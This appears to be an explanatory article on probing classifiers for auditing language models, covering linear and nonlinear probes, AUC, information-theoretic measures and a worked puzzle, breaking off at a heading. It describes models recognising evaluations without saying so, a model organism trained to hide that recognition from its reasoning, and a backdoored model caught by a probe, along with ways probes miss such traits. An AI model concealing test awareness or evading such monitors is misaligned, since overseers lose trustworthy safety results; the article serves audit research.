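# Control tasks, description length and other checks on nonlinear probes in model audits

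## What probes are and the two ways they can mislead an audit

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a neural network's internal state. They run text through the network with its weights frozen, record the numbers it computes along the way, and fit the classifier to use those numbers to predict a label, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a request is harmful. In the first studies of this kind, around 2015, researchers examined what linguistic information word vectors hold. Auditors of large language models now use the same method to look for things that a model's written output leaves out.

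A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, called the activation at that layer and token position and written h below. A probe usually receives only this vector. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's score depends on the model and its training data, the probe itself, and the labelled examples the probe learns from.

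The choice of layer and token matters too. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes 480 probes for one model, one for each combination of 80 layers and six training datasets. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes on the last token of the prompt worked best in the middle-to-late layers of five of the six models. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they separated the classes only in the first few layers and performed near chance in later ones. A probe's failure at one position is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the network.

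### What an audit looks for inside a model

A common target is evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that a prompt is a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results overstate its safety. Developers usually measure this awareness by having a second language model search the first one's written reasoning for remarks about being evaluated. This method misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. The unprompted remarks alone would have suggested that awareness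 was falling.

In the June 2026 system card released with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that rates of evaluation awareness were significant and that this awareness was "not always verbalized". The system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview has separate sections on measuring unverbalised evaluation awareness and on inhibiting its internal representations.

To train a probe for such a property, an auditor needs labeled examples. The auditor usually averages the activations for prompts framed as tests, does the same for prompts framed as ordinary use, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a new activation scores high if it lies far along that direction. The auditor then tests the probe on held-out examples, which were not used to fit it. If the split puts near-copies of training examples in the held-out data, the probe can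 score well on them by memorization.

Labels are hard to get because the source of a prompt does not show whether the model took it for a test. Donnelly and colleagues got around this by building a model organism, which is a model trained to have a known trait. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to keep that recognition out of its reasoning. The sign gave them a label for each prompt that they could check a probe against.

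### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. It requires a threshold, the score above which the probe answers yes, and it depends on how common each label is. Under the system prompt that Donnelly and colleagues used for their main probe tests, the organism emitted its sign on 14.8% of prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. Always answering no would therefore have given an accuracy of about 85%.

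AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold and does not reward guessing the commoner label. Take one positive and one negative example at random, with activations h⁺ and h⁻, and let s be the probe's score. Then

AUC = P( s(h⁺) > s(h⁻) ), with ties counting half.

A value of 1 means the probe ranks every such pair correctly, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means it tends to rank pairs backwards. The best of the ten linear probes that Donnelly and colleagues tried had a median AUC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, so it ranked pairs correctly about two times in three.

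A good AUC does not give the auditor a working threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUC when moved from a base model to two of its successors, but a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another.

### What a linear probe cannot read

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, adds a constant, and turns the result into a probability:

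p(h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. With more than two classes, the probe uses a matrix in place of w and the softmax function in place of σ. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. In either case, the boundary between two classes is flat. The averaging recipe above also yields a linear probe, with w set by subtraction.

A one-hidden-layer probe inserts an intermediate step:

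p(h) = σ( v · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ ).

The matrix W₁ forms several weighted sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and v combines the results. The kink in ReLU lets the boundary bend. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) call the multi-class version MLP-1, after "multilayer perceptron", the general name for networks of this form.

Four points in the plane show what the bend is worth. Suppose that an activation has just two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and that the label is their exclusive or (XOR): positive when exactly one coordinate is 1. For a linear score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b to separate the classes at zero, the two positive points require

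w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0,

and the two negative points require

b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the first pair of inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the second gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No weights satisfy both, so collecting more data would not help. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four points correctly, and even that overstates how well it separates the classes. With any weights, it ranks exactly half of the positive-negative pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.5.

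Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem. Let u₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and u₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and let the score be u₁ − 2u₂ − 0.5.

| x₁, x₂ | XOR label | u₁ | u₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | negative | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0, 1 | positive | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | positive | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | negative | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |

Something close to this happened with Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that linear probes read the colour of the discs on each square poorly and that probes with one hidden layer read it well. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that this was because the network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, who changes every turn. Colour is then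 an XOR, since a disc is white when either it belongs to the player to move or black is to move, but not both. Linear probes for black, white or empty never got above 75.0% accuracy at any layer, while nonlinear ones reached 98.7%. Linear probes for mine, yours or empty reached 99.6%.

Even the 75% is less impressive than it seems. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) showed that knowing who placed each disc, while ignoring the captures that flip discs over, is enough to tell black from white with 80% accuracy.

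### Missed detection and false detection

An auditor who had run only the linear black-and-white probe on Othello-GPT might have reported that the network does not track the board. In a missed detection like this, the audit reports that a property is not encoded when the network encodes it in a form the probe cannot decode. In an audit for evaluation awareness, a missed detection falsely reassures the developer, who takes the safety scores at face value, and nobody has a reason to look again after a negative finding.

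The weak probes on the section-sign model are probably also a missed detection. When Donnelly and colleagues told the model that it was not under evaluation, the sign almost disappeared from its answers, so information about being tested must pass through the activations somewhere. It is less clear whether the probes missed it because they were linear. The researchers had fitted them on the original model and applied them to the retrained one, and the direction the probes had learned may have shifted during retraining. An Activation Oracle, a language model tuned to answer questions about an activation, is far from linear, yet its median AUC was only 0.632.

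A false detection is the opposite error, in which an auditor reports that the activations encode a property when the probe's success has another cause. In the same experiments, one probe reached an AUC of 0.931 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, but stayed near 0.5 on the other three benchmarks. The BBH prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the section sign with an AUC of 0.973. An auditor who saw only the BBH result could have reported that the probe detected hidden test awareness.

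Garg found a similar problem in published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations. The probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98, but a classifier that counted short word sequences in the conversation, without access to the model, scored between 0.92 and 0.98. The role-played conversations had been written to reveal those attributes. Garg notes that these scores don't show whether the model represents the user.

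False detections damage the auditor's credibility, waste the developer's work, and can do further harm if someone deploys the probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that its probes for harmful requests responded partly to wording. On an independent set of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign ones that sounded harmful.

### Why a wider probe trades one error for the other

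More expressive probes can prevent some missed detections, but not all. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers 12 tasks on six models. In ten of the 72 task-model combinations, adding a vector to the activations steered the model into doing the task, but the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to intermediate activations, failed to recover the answer. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units recovered it in five of those ten.

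On another task, naming the colour of an object, the same probe's top ten guesses included the right answer 82% to 88% of the time. But the probe scored 88% to 99% when the labels were randomly assigned, and guessing the ten most common answers without looking at the input scores about 88%. Without these comparisons, the study would have reported that colour was decodable in all six models.

If no two inputs produce the same activation, one can in principle recover the input x from its activation h. Any label that one can compute from x is then also computable from h, by recovering x and applying the rule. A large enough probe can approximate the two steps together, and with enough examples it can learn to do so. As Hewitt and Liang state, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a lossless encoding. Such a probe would succeed equally well whether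 or not the model had ever worked out the property.

In the XOR example, the probe with two hidden units gets all four points right, but this score doesn't settle how to describe the activations. One could say that they encode XOR nonlinearly, or equally that they hold two separate facts, x₁ and x₂, which the probe combines. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, make this distinction between a property that is *encoded in* a representation and one that is merely *computable from* it.

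The argument does not invalidate every nonlinear result, because real probes have limited size and data. In *Emergent World Representations*, nonlinear probes on a randomised Othello-GPT got 25% to 26% of squares wrong, almost no better than linear ones. The nonlinear probes could not reconstruct the board by themselves from the untrained network's activations, so their success on the trained network is stronger evidence that the network represents the board.

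### Present, easy to extract, used

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 also states that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware" that some of its actions are transgressive while it carries them out. A reader needs to know which of three claims a sentence like this is based on before relying on it.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that some function of the activations predicts the label better than guessing. This may be close to trivial for anything computable from the prompt, but it can still be what an auditor needs. Barez and colleagues consider searching for encoded sensitive information a proper use of probes, but they warn against concluding from a low score that the information is absent.

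A stronger claim is that the information is easy to extract, meaning that a simple probe or a few examples are enough. Ease of extraction is a matter of degree, and it suits comparisons between layers or models. Belinkov concludes that better controls and metrics can support such relative claims, but that absolute claims about the quality of a representation remain hard to defend.

A probe score can't establish the third claim, that the model uses the information, because that claim is about behaviour. Nanda and colleagues tested it by adding their probe's direction to Othello-GPT's activations to change the owner of a disc, then checking the predicted moves against the altered board. Errors fell from an average of 2.72 per position without the intervention to 0.10 with it. But Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers removed grammatical properties that probes had detected well,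 and the model's language modelling did not necessarily get much worse.

The claim an audit needs to support depends on its purpose. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe that detected when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. That may be enough for an alarm. An auditor who says that a model scores well on safety tests *because* it recognises them is claiming that the model uses that recognition. Researchers disagree about whether a probe ought to measure the presence of information, how easily it can be extracted or whether the model uses it, but the available checks divide fairly cleanly among the three. Control tasks, comparisons with simpler explanations and properly set thresholds test whether a high score is evidence of presence at all. Description length measures ease of extraction, and interventions on the activations test use.

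## Deciding what a successful probe is meant to show

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) make the case for asking only whether information about a property is present in a representation. They recommend always using the probe that predicts best, however large it is, which contradicts the usual advice to keep probes simple. The recommendation follows from their definition of probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation and a property.

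### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a label is before anyone looks at the activations:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), summed over the possible labels y.

Donnelly and colleagues' model put its section sign on 14.8% of WildChat prompts, so the entropy of that label is about 0.60 bits per prompt. A fair coin has 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains once the activation h is known is the conditional entropy

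H(Y | h) = E[ −log₂ p(y | h) ],

where E is the average over examples and p(y | h) is the true probability of the label given the activation. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h).

Nobody knows p(y | h), so nobody can compute this directly. A probe supplies its own probabilities, q(y | h), and the auditor can measure its average loss, or cross-entropy:

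H_q = E[ −log₂ q(y | h) ].

Subtracting the conditional entropy from the cross-entropy gives

H_q − H(Y | h) = E[ log₂ ( p(y | h) / q(y | h) ) ].

The right-hand side is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, and it is never negative. To see why, turn the fraction over. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log₂(q/p) is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p. That average is Σ p · (q/p), which is at most 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. So H_q is at least as large as H(Y | h), and therefore

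I(Y; h) ≥ H(Y) − H_q.

The better the probe, the closer the bound comes to the true value. For English part-of-speech tags, Pimentel and colleagues estimated a label entropy of 3.61 bits. Their best probe on BERT, an early language model, had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's representations carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag. To get each estimate, they trained 50 probes, kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data and measured its loss on test data. The loss has to be measured on data the probe wasn't trained on, because a probe that has memorised its training examples has almost no loss on them, which would make the bound meaningless.

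The probe's loss gives only a lower bound on how much information the activations carry about the label. If a probe for the section sign had a loss of 0.45 bits, the activations would carry at least 0.15 of the label's 0.60 bits of entropy. If the loss were 0.60 bits, the auditor would have learned nothing about how much they carry. AUC cannot replace the loss, because it depends only on the order of the scores. An overconfident probe can rank examples well and still have a loss above the label entropy. An auditor who wants to make claims in bits has to keep the probe's probabilities and report the loss.

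Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score shows that the representation h encodes a property or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy", because learning the task means learning p(y | h), the distribution of labels given the representation. The probe receives only h, so if it predicts new labels better than their base rate allows, h must carry information about them.

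That argument is sound for the quantity they define, but it leaves out much of what an auditor means by a false detection. The section-sign probe probably picked up the first word of each BBH prompt. It was still a success by the mutual-information standard, since the activations did carry information about the label, but an auditor would be mistaken to call that information test awareness.

### Why presence is too weak a claim

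Pimentel and colleagues then prove a theorem that undermines their own definition as a guide to models. It relies on the data-processing inequality, by which no function f of an input x can carry more information about a label than x does:

I(Y; f(x)) ≤ I(Y; x).

It also needs the network to be injective, which is the condition from the previous section that no two inputs produce the same activations. Let g be the function that recovers the input. Applying the inequality once for the network and once for the inverse gives

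I(Y; x) ≥ I(Y; h(x)) ≥ I(Y; g(h(x))) = I(Y; x).

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. The activations contain exactly as much information about the property as the text does.

In 2020 the assumption that different sentences produce different activations rested on the argument that countably many sentences map into a continuous space, where exact coincidences have probability zero. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues have since proved it for decoder-only transformers, the usual design for large language models, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). If the initial weights are random, different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. They also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs for each model, and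 found no two alike. Their algorithm reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each in GPT-2 Small without an error, using one layer's activations at every position and taking 28 seconds on average. Efficient recovery from the last activation alone remains an open problem. The proof does not cover weights rounded to a few bits, although tests on such models also found no identical activations.

This makes it nearly uninformative for an audit to report that information is "present". Suppose the label records whether a prompt comes from a benchmark. If the wording of the prompts gives any clue to that, the activations carry the same clue at the last token of every layer, whether or not the network is trained. Without running the model, an auditor could report that information about evaluation is present. The same holds if the label is the model's own reaction, such as whether it goes on to print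 a section sign. The prompt and the weights fix the probability of that reaction, so an unlimited probe could recover the prompt and compute the probability with its own copy of the network. Pimentel and colleagues accept that perfect probes would teach us about language and nothing about the representation.

Real probes are far from perfect. In results from Pimentel and colleagues, a probe on BERT had a loss of 0.36 bits for Basque part-of-speech tags, while a probe on fastText vectors, which ignore context, had a loss of 0.29. BERT's representation determines the word, and therefore its fastText vector, so it cannot carry less information about the tags than that vector does. Pimentel and colleagues attribute BERT's higher loss to limited training data. If scores can differ when the information does not, they must partly reflect how easily a probe can extract it.

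### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this into a definition by limiting who does the predicting. Let V be a probe family. The uncertainty that remains for that family is the lowest average loss that any of its members can reach:

H_V(Y | h) = inf over q in V of E[ −log₂ q(y | h) ],

where "inf" (infimum) is the lowest value that the family can reach or approach. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for members that ignore the activation. Usable information is the difference:

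I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h).

The family V must include probes that ignore their input, so that usable information is never negative. A linear probe ignores its input when its weights are zero. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For ordinary probe families, it is less than or equal to mutual information.

An auditor calculates the same number under either view, by subtracting the probe's held-out loss from the label entropy. Under the first view, the result is a lower bound on a property of the activations alone. Under the second, it estimates a property of the activations and the probe family together, so the number can't be interpreted unless the report names the family.

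Encryption shows how far usable information can diverge from mutual information. Xu and colleagues take a text and a version encrypted with a public key. With unlimited computing power, one can work out either from the other, so both have the same mutual information with the topic of the text. A family of ordinary text classifiers cannot decrypt the message, so for that family the encrypted version has almost no usable information about the topic, and decrypting it produces plenty. This does not violate the data-processing inequality, which assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power. Such a predictor gains nothing from being given the decrypted text because it could decrypt the message itself.

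The XOR example from the previous section shows the same result in numbers. If the four points are equally common, the label has an entropy of 1 bit, and because the two coordinates determine the label, the mutual information is also 1 bit. The best linear probe on x₁ and x₂ outputs 0.5 for every point, which gives a loss of 1 bit per example, so the usable information is zero. If the probe instead reads the two hidden units u₁ and u₂, a linear score separates the classes, and multiplying that score by a large enough constant brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. One layer of processing has raised the usable information for linear probes from 0 bits to 1, while the mutual information has stayed at 1. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states the general rule that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information and low usable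 information.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used this theory to answer the 2020 argument. They suggest that a unique whole number assigned to each sentence would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation of the sentence, but would be far less useful. They accept the theorem and conclude that estimating mutual information was never the point of probing. The two sides partly agree, since Pimentel and colleagues had themselves urged researchers to turn to ease of extraction. They said nobody had properly defined it, with the possible exception of the theory of usable information.

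Usable information also has a practical advantage, since its estimates come with an error bound. Suppose that every log-probability lies between −B and B. Xu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from N examples differs from the true value by at most

4R + 2B √( 2 log(1/δ) / N ).

R is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well the log-probabilities of its members can match random noise on N examples. It is usually larger for wider probes, so they need more data for an equally tight guarantee. When a wide probe does badly on new data, the auditor may have had too few examples. The definition also leaves out how many examples it takes to find the best member of the family, which description length does capture.

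### Which probe family should count as easy

Suppose an auditor trains new probes on the section-sign model's own activations, and a linear probe reaches an AUC of 0.66 while one with a single hidden layer reaches 0.90. On the mutual-information view, the second result replaces the first because it comes from the better probe, whereas on the usable-information view both results stand as findings about different probe families. The developer still wants to know whether the model itself can easily access the information, and neither definition settles this until someone chooses V.

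Linear probes are well justified on the network's last activation because they have the same form as the output layer, which multiplies that activation by a matrix and applies softmax. Earlier layers pass their activations to attention heads, which mix information between tokens, and to blocks that are themselves networks with one hidden layer. Such a block could compute XOR in one step, so a linear probe on a middle layer can miss information that the next block could use.

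Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose that a probe should have the same form as the component that receives the activation. They tested this on attention heads, which use two matrices to compute a weight for every pair of words. They froze the model, trained two new matrices of the same size, and used the resulting weights to predict which words a sentence's syntax tree connects. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits about its tree. The probe extracted up to 28.0 of those bits from BERT, while a more restricted version, which used the same matrix for both, extracted 23. From an untrained network with the same architecture, the probe could not extract most of the tree.

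This is good evidence that training made syntax available to the attention heads, though not that the heads use it. It also shows how much a narrower probe can miss. When the researchers applied the same calculation to BERT's real attention weights, no head produced a close match to a syntax tree. The heads might divide the work among themselves, but the probe can't show whether they do. As the researchers say, what a component could extract is only an upper limit on what it does extract. The probe's weights are free to fit the auditor's labels, whereas the model's weights were trained on something else.

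The principle is also hard to apply to more than one component at a time. A 60-layer model has 30 more layers after layer 30, and a probe with the form of all of them would itself be a large language model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested something close to such a probe in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* The method, LIT, feeds one model's activations into a second language model trained to answer questions about them. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, LIT averaged 64% on a set of factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B also averaged 64% when it read the original text instead.

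In another experiment, Li and colleagues taught facts about invented people to the second model but not the first. The second model still answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing may explain the lower figures. The higher figures suggest that the second model recovered the person's name from the first model's activations and supplied the fact from its own training. An auditor could easily have concluded that the first model knew these facts.

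Removing all limits on the family makes matters worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied maps that translate a network's activations into the steps of a proposed algorithm, which researchers then check by intervening on the activations. They proved that arbitrarily complex maps can match any network to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions, including injectivity. In their experiments, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised language models, on a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something. Even a successful intervention is therefore weak evidence that a network implements an algorithm if the map has unlimited capacity.

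The same experiments suggest that it is better to ask how simple a map can be and still succeed. For a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map succeeded almost perfectly at every stage of training, and even before training began. Its success was therefore no evidence of what the model had learned. Simpler maps succeeded only later, and linear ones came close only in the fully trained model, so the smallest successful map shrank as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues still see no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy, and say that the earlier debate about probes never found one.

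No single family of probes is correct for every audit. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, to be chosen for reasons independent of the results. For an auditor, this means writing the family down before training any probes. If the auditor picks it after seeing the scores, "easy to extract" means only that some probe worked. A linear family suits a claim about the output layer or about what a monitor that uses little compute could detect. A probe with one hidden layer better suits a claim about what the next block could read, provided that the auditor also runs it on an untrained network.

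| Claim in the audit | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The activations carry information about the property | A held-out loss below the label entropy, from any probe; if the prompt's text already predicts the label, this finding says little about the model |
| The property is easy to extract | Usable information for a family named in advance, compared with a control task and a randomly initialised model |
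| The property is easier to extract in one layer or model than in another | The same family, labels and number of examples in both, preferably with description lengths |
| The next component could read the property | A probe with that component's form and size, and the same probe on an untrained network |
| The model uses the property | An intervention on the activations that changes the model's behaviour as predicted |

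## Choosing a series of probes from linear to nonlinear

When an auditor has to choose probes before seeing any results, naming an ordered series, from a linear probe to one with a large hidden layer, and reporting the score at every step is safer than naming a single family. The step where the score jumps helps show how the property is encoded, because each family can fit some arrangements of the data and not others. A probe with a large hidden layer, run alone, may find the property but would not show the form of the encoding.

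### The families and what each can catch

In the table, the activation h has d coordinates. The last column gives the number of parameters that training fits to the labels when d is 4,096, the width of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Probe family | Score | Encodings it can catch | Fitted numbers at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | w · h + b | A direction | 4,097 |
| Norm | a‖h‖² + b | The overall length of the activation | 2 |
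| Distance from a centre c | a‖h − c‖² + b | A ball of positives inside a shell of negatives, or the reverse | 4,098 |
| Quadratic on k principal components z | zᵀAz + w · z + b | Magnitude on one axis, XOR, opposite arcs of a circle | 91 for k = 12 |
| Low-rank polynomial of degree N | w · h + b + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · h)ᵏ, for k = 2 to N and r = 1 to R | The same on the full activation, and codes that alternate more often | 1,052,929 for N = 5, R = 64 |
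| Kernel | Σᵢ αᵢ K(h, hᵢ) | Most smooth boundaries, given enough examples | One per training example |
| Small hidden layer, 16 units | v · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ | Boundaries with a few bends | 65,569 |
| Large hidden layer, 1,024 units | The same | Boundaries with many bends | 4,196,353 |

The norm ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, and its square is the sum of the squared coordinates. Multiplying out the distance from a centre gives

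a‖h − c‖² = a‖h‖² − 2a c · h + a‖c‖².

The middle term is a weighted sum and the last is a constant. An auditor can therefore fit this probe as a linear probe with ‖h‖² as an extra input.

Neither of these probes can compute XOR. When every coordinate is 0 or 1, squaring changes nothing, so ‖h‖² equals x₁ + x₂, which a linear probe can already compute. Both probes lack the product of the two coordinates. A quadratic probe includes all such products, so it can compute the score x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which is 1 for the two positive points and 0 for the two negative ones.

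A full quadratic probe has d(d + 1)/2 second-order terms, which comes to 8,390,656 when d is 4,096, and few audits have that many labelled prompts. To reduce the number of terms, the auditor can use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the activations vary most, and keep only the first few. Twelve components need 78 second-order terms, and the linear weights and the constant bring the total to 91. With 1,000 labelled prompts, there are about eleven examples for each fitted parameter.

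PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can discard a low-variance direction that matters to the property. The auditor can partly remedy this by repeating the fit with more components or by adding the directions of linear probes for related properties. The auditor should also compute the components from the training examples alone, since otherwise the held-out activations influence the probe.

A low-rank polynomial avoids the need for PCA. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) replace the table of weights for each degree with R learned directions uᵣ, project the activation onto each one and raise the result to the required power. Each degree then needs R(d + 1) parameters. At a width of 4,096, the full table would need about 11.5 billion weights for the third-order terms alone. The coefficients λ must be able to take either sign, because a quadratic form without negative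 coefficients can only rise as the projections grow in magnitude, so it cannot give its highest score to activations near the middle of an axis.

Circular encodings show why a probe may need a higher-degree polynomial. Suppose a network places the twelve months at equal steps around a circle, with January at angle zero and coordinates x = cos θ and y = sin θ. A straight line can cut off any run of neighbouring months, so a linear probe can pick out winter. The spring and autumn months form two opposite arcs, which no line can separate from the other six months. The quadratic score y² − x² can, because it is positive from March to May and from September to November and negative in the other months. The lowest-degree polynomial that can pick out the even-numbered months has degree six.

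Probes with a hidden layer come last because they can imitate the other families. Two hidden units can compute a magnitude, since ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) = |t|, or reproduce any linear probe, since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. The best probe with a hidden layer is therefore at least as good as the best linear probe. If a trained one scores lower than the linear probe on held-out data, the auditor had too few examples or trained it badly.

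Parameter counts are only a rough guide to capacity. A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 activations, provided the activations are affinely independent. An auditor with 1,000 prompts can therefore expect perfect training accuracy from the linear probe and from every wider family that uses the full activation. The quadratic probe on twelve components comes later in the series but has much less capacity to fit noise.

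### How to read the eigenvalues of a quadratic probe

A quadratic probe has an advantage over a hidden layer: the auditor can work out the shape of its boundary from its weights. The matrix A is symmetric, so it has k perpendicular eigenvectors qᵢ of length one, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ, and

zᵀAz = Σ λᵢ (qᵢ · z)².

The quadratic part of the score is thus a weighted sum of squared projections. As the activation moves away from the middle along an axis, in either direction, the score rises if that axis has a positive eigenvalue and falls if it has a negative one.

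| Eigenvalues | Where the probe scores high | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All negligible beside the linear weights | One side of a flat boundary | An ordinary linear feature |
| One dominates and is negative | A slab around the middle of one axis | The hidden feature in the puzzle below |
| One dominates and is positive | Both ends of one axis | XOR |
| All of one sign and of similar size | Inside or outside a closed ellipsoid | Distance from a centre |
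| Two large ones of opposite sign | Two opposite wedges | Spring or autumn on the circle of months |

The table includes XOR because it can also be written as (x₁ − x₂)². The matrix for this score has 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The score therefore varies along only one axis, which points along the difference between the two coordinates.

In the same example, the score x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ agrees with (x₁ − x₂)² on all four points, yet its matrix has eigenvalues of 1 and −1, which would suggest opposite wedges. A real dataset with little variation may also fail to distinguish two such formulas. The auditor should therefore treat any structure suggested by the spectrum as a hypothesis and test it by fitting a new probe on the suspected axis alone.

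Two other details affect the reading. A large eigenvalue means little if the activations hardly vary along its axis, so it is better to rank the axes by |λᵢ| times the standard deviation of (qᵢ · z)². And the linear weights move the middle of the slab. If t is the projection on an axis and w the linear weight along it, then

λt² + wt = λ(t + w/2λ)² − w²/4λ,

which puts the middle at t = −w/2λ instead of at zero.

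### A worked example: the BlueDot puzzle

BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, published a puzzle with a planted nonlinear feature. A small network takes a vector that represents a short text and answers eight yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether it mentions food, a country or a person. The network is more than 95% accurate on each question. The solver has to find which of the eight features the network stores nonlinearly in a layer of 64 coordinates. The account below comes from one unreviewed write-up of a solution.

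The solver first fitted a linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer for every feature. For seven features, both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487, while the probe with a hidden layer had an AUC of 0.987. The solver then checked whether "country" might be a simple combination of two other features, which any audit needs to test separately. None of the 63 ways to combine two other labels with AND, OR or XOR matched "country" more than 51.2% of the time.

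Next came two attempts at a geometric explanation. In the first, the solver assigned each activation to the nearer of the two class averages and got an accuracy of 0.495. The solver concluded that texts mentioning a country have no single centre, but this doesn't follow. If the class averages are c₀ and c₁, then

‖h − c₀‖² − ‖h − c₁‖² = 2(c₁ − c₀) · h + ‖c₀‖² − ‖c₁‖².

The squared length of h cancels out, so choosing the nearer average is a *linear* probe. It would fail in the same way on a ball of positives inside a shell of negatives, where both averages lie in the middle and the correct test uses the distance from one centre.

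The second attempt used only the activation norm and had an AUC of 0.21, or 0.79 with the score reversed. Activations for texts that mention a country tend to have smaller norms, but this explains only part of the pattern.

A quadratic probe on eight principal components, with 36 second-order terms, then reached an AUC of 0.973. The AUC was already 0.86 with two components and levelled off at about 0.99 with twelve. Of the eight eigenvalues, one was positive and seven were negative. The largest in magnitude was −8.47, more than three times the next. The mixed signs make the surface strictly a saddle, but because one eigenvalue is so much larger than the rest, the high-scoring region is close to a slab. The solver tested this by keeping only the dominant axis, which gave an AUC of 0.944.

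To identify the axis, the solver compared it with the directions of the linear probes for the other seven features. The axis had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the "food" direction, where 1 would mean the same direction, and no more than 0.4 with any other. The squared projection on the food direction alone predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976, slightly better than the quadratic probe on eight components.

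The network therefore uses one axis for two features. The sign of the projection gives "food", and a projection near zero gives "country". Texts with neither feature lie at one end of the axis, followed by those with only a country, those with both, and those with only food. A single cut in the middle separates texts with food from those without, but no single cut separates texts with a country from the rest, because they occupy the middle. The labels were almost perfectly independent, with 368, 386, 381 and 365 examples of the four combinations, so the food probe could not have predicted "country" through a correlation between the two.

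The puzzle is small and was designed to have this property, so it doesn't show how often large models share an axis in this way. The same order of work still applies to them. The solver first used a hidden layer to discover that there was something to find, then went back to narrower probes until a single squared projection accounted for nearly all of it. An auditor who repeats this should test the final axis on examples not used in the search.

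### Onion codes

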